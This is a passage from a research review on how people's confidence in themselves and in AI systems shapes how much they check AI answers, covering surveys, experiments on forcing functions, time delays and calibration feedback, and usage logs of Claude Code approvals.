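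People's confidence in their ability to do the task is a less reliable predictor of how much they check than their confidence in evaluating the result. Someone confident in doing the task may not consult the AI at all, which leaves nothing to check. They may also keep their own answer when the AI disagrees, as confident people usually did with the visual reasoning puzzles. This protects them from the AI's mistakes, but they also miss its correct answers, and they may never have examined its reasoning. An expert may also glance at an AI's draft, feel sure it is right and stop there. So a study that finds self-confident people accept less advice hasn't shown that they check more.

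### From plant operators to AI advice

Researchers studied trust in automation alongside self-confidence long before today's chatbots. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments in which people could operate a simulated pasteurisation plant by hand or leave parts of it to three automatic controllers. As they worked, they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. When faults occurred, their trust changed gradually over several trials.

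A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much people used the controllers. In a 1994 article, Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, concluded that people generally used the automation when they trusted it more than themselves, and took over when they trusted themselves more.

That rule concerns who does the work, but the fourth experiment came closer to measuring checking because it recorded what information people looked at while they ran the plant. People monitored the controllers more often when they didn't trust them. However, some patterns of monitoring were associated with poor performance, so how people monitored mattered as well as how often.

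In a later study of AI advice, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022, *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*) varied people's good and bad experiences with an AI and modelled how their confidence in the AI and in themselves changed. Whether people accepted the AI's suggestions depended on their self-confidence rather than their confidence in the AI.

Chong and colleagues also found that people often blamed themselves for bad results and kept relying on a poor AI. A person who follows bad advice and gets a bad result concludes that their own judgment is weak. Their self-confidence falls, so they accept the AI's next suggestion more readily, even though its advice led to the bad result.

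In the event-planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues, confidence in the AI was about as strongly related to asking for advice as self-confidence was. Randomly assigned advice raised confidence in the AI but not average self-confidence. By Lee and Moray's rule, that change would make people rely on the AI more.

### What knowledge workers report

The largest study of both kinds of confidence in real work is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025). They recruited 319 people online who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three tasks they had done with it, and the researchers kept 936 of these examples.

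For each task, people said whether they had thought critically. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the AI could do the task, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the output. They reported thinking critically in 59% of the tasks. The table shows how the odds of reporting this changed with each rating when the other ratings stayed the same.

| One point more confidence in | Odds of reporting critical thinking |
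|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | Halved |
| One's own ability to do the task | 30% higher |
| One's own ability to evaluate the output | 36% higher |

For example, someone with a 60% chance of thinking critically would have a 43% chance if their confidence in the AI were one point higher, and a 27% chance if it were two points higher. To offset one more point of confidence in the AI, they would need more than two and a half more points of confidence in their own ability to do the task.

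In this study, how hard people thought about the AI's suggestions was therefore more strongly related to their confidence in the AI than to their self-confidence, while Chong and colleagues found that self-confidence determined whether people accepted the suggestions. These outcomes differ, since a person can think hard about a suggestion and then accept it, or reject it without thinking. Perhaps confidence in the AI mainly affects whether people examine an answer, and self-confidence mainly affects whose answer they use. Nobody has tested this in a single experiment.

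People's general trust in AI was unrelated to critical thinking once the analysis included their confidence in the AI for the specific task. Shaw and Nave found that general trust predicted who followed faulty advice, but they did not have people rate their confidence in the AI for each task. People may trust an AI to tidy up an email but not to draft a contract, and a general questionnaire combines both kinds of trust into one score.

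In the survey, 114 people described comparing the AI's output with outside sources. A nurse, for instance, checked a leaflet for patients newly diagnosed with diabetes against her hospital's guidelines. Others ran the code the AI had written, or compared its text with a client's requirements.

When people explained why they hadn't thought critically, or what had got in the way, 83 described trusting or relying on the AI. But 55 said the task was trivial, 44 said they lacked time, and 58 found the output hard to inspect, often because they didn't know the subject. One sales representative, who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, used AI to save time. Someone in that position might doubt an answer and still not check it. Others doubted that they could do the task themselves, such as writing a legal letter, and accepted the AI's version by default.

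### The limits of self-report

The survey can't establish that trusting the AI made people think less. Thinking less could also keep trust high, because someone who never checks the AI's answers finds no mistakes and so has no reason to lose confidence. People may also rate the AI highly to justify having accepted its work.

Easy or unimportant tasks could also explain part of the relation. The analysis accounted for whether a task involved creating something, finding information or getting advice, but not for how hard or important it was. For example, people would reasonably trust an AI to summarise the minutes of a routine meeting and not check the summary closely.

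The study also measured more than checking, since "critical thinking" included setting goals and rewording prompts. Participants judged for themselves whether they had thought critically. Lee and colleagues noticed that some confused finding the work easier with needing less effort to think critically, particularly when they liked the AI's answer. The sample was also young, with 72% under 35.

Most importantly, nobody examined the outputs, so the survey can't show whether people who reported less critical thinking missed more errors or had correctly judged that the AI was reliable on those tasks.

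### Following people over time

Studying the effects of regular use requires measurements over time. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* reports a survey of students and staff at a German university campus, conducted three times over about six months. Daily AI use rose from 52% in the first wave to 96% in the third.

The table shows the share of respondents who believed that most or all of the AI's results were correct, and the share who said they could check a solution. The samples were tiny: 19, 32 and 23 people answered the question about the AI's results on simple problems, and similar numbers answered the other questions.

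| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple problems: most or all AI results correct | 83% | 88% | 78% |
| Simple problems: could check | 100% | 94% | 86% |
| Difficult problems: most or all AI results correct | 42% | 72% | 73% |
| Difficult problems: could check | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| Complex problems: most or all AI results correct | 32% | 48% | 45% |
| Complex problems: could check | 65% | 73% | 59% |

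On difficult problems, people in the last wave were more confident in the AI's answers than people in the first wave, and less confident in their own ability to check them. If regular use caused both changes, they would reinforce each other, because each makes checking seem less worthwhile.

However, the drop in reported ability to check difficult problems is based on few people. Three of 35 said they couldn't check them in the second wave, and seven of 22 said so in the third. People also joined and left between waves, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%, so the later groups may have contained more people who found the problems hard. The researchers ran no significance tests and had no comparison group. The AI may also have improved over the six months, which would justify greater belief in its answers.

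The study didn't measure how often people checked AI answers either. The share who used AI to check whether something was correct rose from 52% to 70%, which could mean that people checked more overall or that they had handed some of the checking to the AI.

Larger changes in judgment may come from learning. In six three-session studies, reported in *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence*, Lee, Cho and colleagues had people rate companies' creditworthiness with an AI that was better at it than they were. As people gained experience, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's advice. Their accuracy also improved, according to *The Confidence Equation*, a summary by the same researchers for the Journal of Management Studies.

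Learning from the AI improves people's first estimates, but it makes their later agreement with the AI weaker evidence that an answer is right, because they may have picked up its mistakes along with its strengths. People whose first estimates are closer to the AI's advice also have less to revise, so fewer revisions after months of use don't necessarily mean that they have become careless.

Repeated use might also change how much confidence people require before they act. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues call such gradual changes "drift" and suggest that people may not notice them. They also expect drift to spread between people, as when one family member's certainty about a chatbot's claims lowers the standard of proof for the whole household. Testing these predictions would require following the same people for months and recording what they verify.

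### Giving up after the AI is gone

Effort can also fall without any rise in confidence. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, in sessions of about 13 to 15 minutes. In the first, people solved 15 fraction problems, beginning with sums such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The AI already had the solutions, so people could get one just by typing "answer?". It then disappeared without warning for the last three. The other group worked alone throughout.

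People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right. The table shows what they did on the last three problems, when neither group had AI.

| | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2: fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

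The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but the AI enabled weak solvers to reach three. This removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone without AI first. People who had used AI still solved fewer problems, but the difference in how often they skipped problems could have been due to chance (p = 0.24). The difference in skipping was clear again in the third experiment, which tested reading comprehension and also counted answers given in under five seconds as skips. The evidence that people solve fewer problems after losing the AI is therefore more consistent than the evidence that they give up more often.

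Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra skipping. After an AI has answered in seconds, people may expect problems to take seconds, so ordinary work feels slow and tiring. Or people who never struggle with a problem may not find out what they can do. The experiments measured neither people's expectations nor their confidence, so both explanations are untested.

The stopping rules show how the first explanation would work. In the earlier worked example, a person alone began at 40% confidence, gained half a point per second and stopped after 50 seconds at 65%. Suppose that a session with an AI leaves this person willing to spend only 30 seconds. They would stop at 55% and either submit a weaker answer or give up. They would end up less sure, whereas someone who stops early because of high confidence ends up surer. An experiment that recorded both time and confidence could distinguish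 the two causes.

Lack of practice is another possible reason for the skipping. People who worked alone had attempted a dozen similar problems, while many in the AI group had copied the answers. The last three problems may therefore have been harder for the AI group, who may have skipped the ones they couldn't do. Practice matters less for the five reading passages in the third experiment than for a dozen fraction problems, so that experiment is better evidence of a change in willingness to try.

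How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they later skipped 13% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications skipped 5%, and people who never had AI skipped 7%. The groups had performed similarly on the opening test, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

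Nobody in these experiments had to check an AI's answer after losing access to the AI. But one way to check an answer is to work the problem out oneself, and people who find that more tiring than they used to would do it less, however much they doubted the AI. *Human Metacognition in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Schneider, 2025) proposes a further hypothesis to test by experiment, that AI help weakens people's monitoring of their own thinking and that this carries over to later decisions made without AI.

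### What logs of real use record

Software logs don't rely on people to remember and describe their own behavior, but they record only part of it. Most of the available figures come from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* compared conversations in which Claude produced a finished product, such as a document or a program, with conversations in which it didn't. When Claude produced one, people gave more direction but evaluated its work less. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning, and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

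A polished result may make people feel that the work is done, which would fit the idea that fluent output raises confidence and reduces checking. But the data are correlational, as Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* acknowledges. People who ask for a program may want different things from people who ask a question. They may also test the program on their own computer, which a log of the conversation wouldn't record.

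Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, originally required users to approve each action by default, but they could let it proceed without asking. Drawing on usage logs, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users did so more often. On its own, this looks as if users trust the agent more and check it less as they gain experience.

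But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that users with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic concluded that users shift from approving each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, so one kind of checking may fall as another rises. But it doesn't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. Someone who no longer approves each step has to interrupt to object, so interruptions could rise even if scrutiny fell. The experienced users are also the people who kept using the product, and they may give it harder tasks.

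Anthropic later reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and took this as a sign that many were clicking without reading. The figure does seem to show that approval had become a formality, but Anthropic was defending a new default that asks for permission less often, so it had a reason to prefer that interpretation.

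The approval rate alone can't show how carefully people check requests. If 3% of the requests were harmful, a careful user who rejected exactly those and an inattentive user who rejected 3% at random would both approve 97%, but the inattentive user would let through nearly all the harmful ones. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know which requests were harmful and how often people approved those.

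## What makes people check more, and does the extra thought help?

People follow fewer of an AI's mistakes if they have to wait for its advice, ask for it, or give their own answer first. But in the best-known test of these measures, overall accuracy didn't rise, apparently because people also made less use of the AI's right answers. Attempts to correct people's confidence or give them more time have had mixed results. Extra thought seems to help most when people use something that can expose the mistake, such as a rule, a separate calculation or another source.

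The stopping rules suggest that a remedy can work in three ways. It can change how confident people are, how much confidence or thought they need before they stop, or the time and effort a check takes and its chance of finding an error. Most of the remedies researchers have tested do more than one of these.

### Correcting people's confidence

People who overrate their own judgment may reject good advice, and people who underrate it may accept bad advice. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, therefore tried to make people's self-confidence match their accuracy. Participants judged from a short profile whether someone had a high income, as in Li and colleagues' experiment.

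The first experiment compared three methods with a control group, in 241 people who worked without AI. One group had to "think the opposite" before rating their confidence, by naming features of the profile that pointed to the other answer and the most likely reason they might be wrong. Another group could bet up to ten coins on each answer. The third group practised on 20 extra cases, learned after each one whether they had been right, and then saw a chart of how often they had been right at each level of confidence.

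All three groups got more answers right than the control group. Thinking the opposite and feedback also improved calibration, but betting didn't, perhaps because a lost bet cost at most five cents. People found thinking the opposite more demanding than the other methods. The control group was the worst calibrated, but its members rated their confidence as more appropriate than the opposite and feedback groups rated theirs, so people who need such help may not know it.

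In another experiment, 57 people received the feedback and 60 didn't, and everyone then did the task with an AI that was right 75% of the time and stated its confidence. The feedback group rejected fewer of the AI's right answers than the other group did, but accepted about as many of its wrong ones. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the answer given with more confidence, whether it was theirs or the AI's. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. But the feedback group made more errors than the other group when the AI gave a wrong answer with high confidence or a right one with low confidence.

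Practice could explain much of the benefit. The feedback group had seen the answers to 20 extra cases, and their first answers were right 78% of the time, more often than the AI's. People who know a task better will reject fewer right answers, however confident they are. When people initially disagreed with the AI, the two groups' final accuracy didn't differ reliably.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, gave similar feedback to 159 people and found no gain from feedback alone. The third who then worked without AI got 62.3% right during practice and 60.4% afterwards, and their calibration didn't improve. Those who answered first and then saw an AI's advice went from 62.9% to 70.3%, but largely by agreeing with the AI. Most of this group were overconfident, and when the AI was wrong, 86% of the overconfident people's final answers were wrong too. Because everyone received feedback,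 the study couldn't test whether people would have followed even more bad advice without it.

Accurate feedback may offer little protection. In Cau and Spano's first study, 116 of 128 people were overconfident, so such feedback would mostly lower people's confidence in themselves without lowering their confidence in the AI. By Lee and Moray's rule, people who lose confidence in themselves but still trust the machine as much should rely on it more.

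Thinking dispositions also affected how people used the advice. Actively open-minded thinking is the tendency to weigh evidence against one's own views and consider other people's opinions. People who scored high on it were more accurate (68% against 63%) and rejected fewer of the AI's right answers. But they also tended to accept more of its wrong ones (86% against 74%, just short of statistical significance), which suggests that people can be open to advice without examining it closely. People who enjoy effortful thinking gave higher estimates of their own accuracy (72% against 66%) but were no more accurate than others.

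### Making people answer, wait or ask

Another approach is to require some thought however sure people feel. Designers call these measures cognitive forcing functions, an idea they took from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "time-outs" interrupt routine decisions. In terms of the stopping rules, a forcing function sets a minimum amount of thought that people must give before they can stop.

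In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing functions with 199 people. Each person looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but on a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. Some people saw the suggestion at once. Those given a forcing function had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

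| | No AI | Advice at once | Answer first, wait or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrates, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing functions didn't differ reliably from one another. When the AI was wrong, people using any of the three did much worse than people working alone.

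The table also implies that forcing made people do worse when the AI was right, because it helped them considerably on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, yet their overall success barely changed. The figures imply that they succeeded on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once. Forcing therefore raised success by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. At those rates, it would raise overall success only if the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time (5 ÷ 24). The five-point loss is a rough estimate that could partly reflect chance. Still, forcing would probably help less as an AI improves, because people would have fewer mistakes to catch and more right answers to reject.

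People rated the system as slightly more complex when they had to answer first, wait for the AI's answer or ask for it (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64 without these steps), but they didn't find the task harder. Only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly liked the system less with these steps, and they also benefited most. When the AI was wrong, they chose the best replacement 11% of the time with the steps and 2% without them. For everyone else, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

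Later results for answering before seeing the AI's answer are less encouraging. Some of Cau and Spano's participants used an AI that adapted to their calibration. Most of this group saw the AI's answer immediately when the AI was confident and answered first only when it wasn't. When the AI was wrong, the overconfident people in this group gave a wrong final answer 76% of the time, compared with 86% for those who always answered first. The difference wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests, but there is no sign here that answering first protected people.

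Changing the stakes is another way to raise the level of confidence people require. Shaw and Nave's rewards and feedback doubled the share of wrong chatbot answers that people rejected, perhaps partly by changing the stakes. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest that people set their own rules in advance, though they haven't tested this. For example, a person could decide to consult an independent source before acting on any AI answer with real consequences, and to wait a minimum time before a high-stakes decision. Such rules would still apply when a fluent answer makes the person feel sure.

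### Prompts to reflect

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check longer pieces of work, rather than single answers, in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing projects, three of which contained planted mistakes. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan. Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth had no prompt.

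People who considered assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts and people who considered changes to the plan accepted the most, but only the difference between these two groups was reliable. None of the prompts was clearly better than having no prompt, so this comparison doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that the assumptions questions reduced over-reliance.

An adjusted analysis in the same paper conflicts with its unadjusted figures in two ways. In the adjusted analysis, the odds of a correct judgment were less than half as high for people who considered assumptions as for people without a prompt, although the assumptions group had the highest unadjusted accuracy of the four groups. The adjusted analysis also implies that people judged faulty drafts more accurately than sound ones, but the unadjusted figures show the opposite. Both conflicts would make sense if the analysis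 had swapped right and wrong judgments. The adjusted result would then favour the assumptions questions over no prompt, but only a corrected analysis could settle this.

People rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination didn't produce better judgments. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, found a similar mismatch. Their 98 participants judged whether 40 claims were true and could ask for advice, which came in eight styles. Step-by-step reasoning and a plain statement of the key facts were associated with the largest gains in accuracy, but people preferred a style that offered plausible, loosely related context. Each style was paired with a different set of five claims, so differences between the claims could explain these results. Even so, designers who keep only the prompts users like may discard useful ones.

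### Giving people more time

In the first experiment of *Deciding Fast and Slow*, 47 people were shown an AI's predictions while they predicted whether students would pass a course. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case and couldn't move on early. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed the AI's correct prediction to create a mistake that people should have been able to spot.

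People rejected 48% of the AI's planted mistakes when they had ten seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time at both time limits, so the extra time didn't simply make them more suspicious of the AI in general. But each person saw only two planted mistakes at each time limit, so the estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a gain of about two to 27 percentage points from the 15 extra seconds.

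A second experiment, with 479 people, gave weaker evidence that extra time helps. One group had 25 seconds for cases where the AI's confidence was low and ten seconds for the rest. When the AI's confidence was low and its prediction was wrong, this group got 37.5% of cases right, compared with 36.4% for people who had about 18 seconds for every case. A third group, which had the same 25 seconds and also saw a label saying the AI's confidence was low, got 43.8% right. No group saw the label without the extra time, so the label alone may have produced that gain. People who worked without the AI for 25 seconds got 61.8% of these cases right, so the extra time recovered very little of the accuracy lost from seeing a wrong prediction.

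Delaying an AI's answer may even make people trust the answer more. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start replying. The delay did not reliably change how many prompts people sent or how often they copied and pasted text. However, people rated the replies as more thoughtful after the longer waits (about 6.1 on a seven-point scale, against 5.8 after two seconds), although the same model wrote them all.

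Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five said they had used the time themselves, for example to plan their next question or reread the instructions. Tan and colleagues didn't measure whether people caught mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second wait may have worked better because people could look at a picture of the meal and form their own answer while they waited.

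### Does longer thought find the mistakes?

Research on reasoning without AI also suggests that extra time alone does little to improve answers. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, gave about 1,700 people problems that often produce biased answers. Prompts to think slowly helped slightly at best, and prompts to answer quickly did more harm than the slow prompts did good. Slower thinking seemed to help when people also knew the rule the problem required, such as the rule that two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one alone.

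This pattern could explain why the two experiments in *Deciding Fast and Slow* had different results. Ten seconds may have been too short for people to use what they knew, so a longer limit helped. Once people had about 18 seconds, another seven made almost no difference.

How people use the extra time also matters. Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020), in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, compared several ways of making people reflect, with about 1,700 participants. Asking people to justify their answers improved their scores on puzzles with tempting wrong answers, as did brief training about common biases. A time delay didn't improve scores, and neither did recalling a past occasion when careful reasoning had worked out well.

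These participants had to produce their own reasons, but a chatbot's user can copy the reasons along with the answer, so asking people to justify their answers might achieve less with AI. Having people write their reasons before they see the chatbot's explanation would be a stronger test of understanding.

### A longer check or a better one?

A check is worth making when p × d × L > c. Spending longer on it raises c, the time and effort it takes, so the extra time is worthwhile only if it also raises d, the chance of finding and fixing an error, by enough. Rereading can raise d for the widgets puzzle, but not for an invented court case or a visual detail from a film.

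Suppose the manager's AI gets 10% of its draft orders wrong and each wrong order costs $500. Rereading a draft costs $5 of her time and catches 10% of the errors, because a wrong price looks as plausible as a right one. This saves an average of $5 per order, so she gains nothing. Comparing the draft with the supplier's price list costs $15 and catches 80% of the errors. This saves an average of $40 per order, for a gain of $25. If she spent twice as long rereading, she would lose money unless she caught at least twice as many errors.

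Making the better check cheaper would help too. At $15, comparing a draft with the price list is worthwhile when more than 3.75% of drafts are wrong. If the software showed the listed price beside each price in the draft and cut the cost to $3, that threshold would fall to 0.75%. This would work even if the manager felt just as sure, provided that she looked at the listed prices.

A second source helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is a weak check, since whatever caused its first mistake may cause it again. A separate calculation is better, but someone who has just read the AI's working may repeat its mistake. Doing the calculation first avoids this, which is a good reason to answer before seeing advice, as long as people make a real attempt. The AI experiments described here didn't compare rereading with an independent check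 of the same length, so the case for the independent check rests mainly on this reasoning.

### What the remedies cost

Someone who consults an AI 40 times a day and waits 30 seconds each time spends 20 minutes a day waiting. In Sabouri and colleagues' experiment, people least liked the style of advice that offered competing interpretations, largely because it seemed to take too long.

Measures that make people check more may also become less effective with repetition. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites research in which forcing functions worsened automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors. Most of the experiments with forcing, feedback and delays lasted between 15 and 30 minutes, too short to show whether people would start to click through the prompts after a month. Claude Code's users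 approved nearly all of its permission requests, which suggests that people might start to click through these prompts too.

Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing functions only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. That would save time and limit fatigue, but it requires predicting which cases those are, and the AI's confidence is an imperfect guide. Selective use can also affect trust. In the second experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, people given extra time only when the AI was unsure agreed with 84% of its confident predictions, while people given the same time for every case agreed with 88%. The researchers suggest that the long pauses on doubtful cases made the AI seem worse than it was. Ten seconds may also have been too little time for the confident cases.

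The table compares the remedies, though the percentages come from different tasks and don't rank them.

| Remedy | Target | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on calibration (Ma and colleagues; Cau and Spano) | Confidence in oneself | Fewer right AI answers rejected in one study, but no clear drop in wrong ones accepted; no gain without AI in the other | 20 practice cases with known answers |
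| Thinking the opposite (Ma and colleagues) | Confidence in one's answer | Better accuracy and calibration without AI | More mental effort |
| Answering first, waiting or asking (Buçinca and colleagues) | Minimum thought before stopping | Wrong advice followed 48% of the time instead of 64%; overall accuracy unchanged | About five points lower accuracy when the AI was right; system seemed more complex |
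| Rewards and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | Stakes and learning | 42% of wrong answers rejected instead of 20% | Money, and answers that somebody already knows |
| Questions about assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | Quality of the check | No clear gain over having no prompt | Extra questions, with no clear rise in workload |
| 25 seconds instead of ten (*Deciding Fast and Slow*) | Time with the AI's answer | 67% of planted mistakes rejected instead of 48%; little sign of a gain from time alone in the second experiment | 15 seconds per case |
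| Slower replies (Tan and colleagues) | Time before the AI's answer | Same logged behaviour; replies seemed more thoughtful | 7 to 18 seconds more per reply |
| Justifying answers or brief training (Isler and colleagues) | Quality of thought | Better scores on puzzles without AI | Time to write reasons or complete the training |
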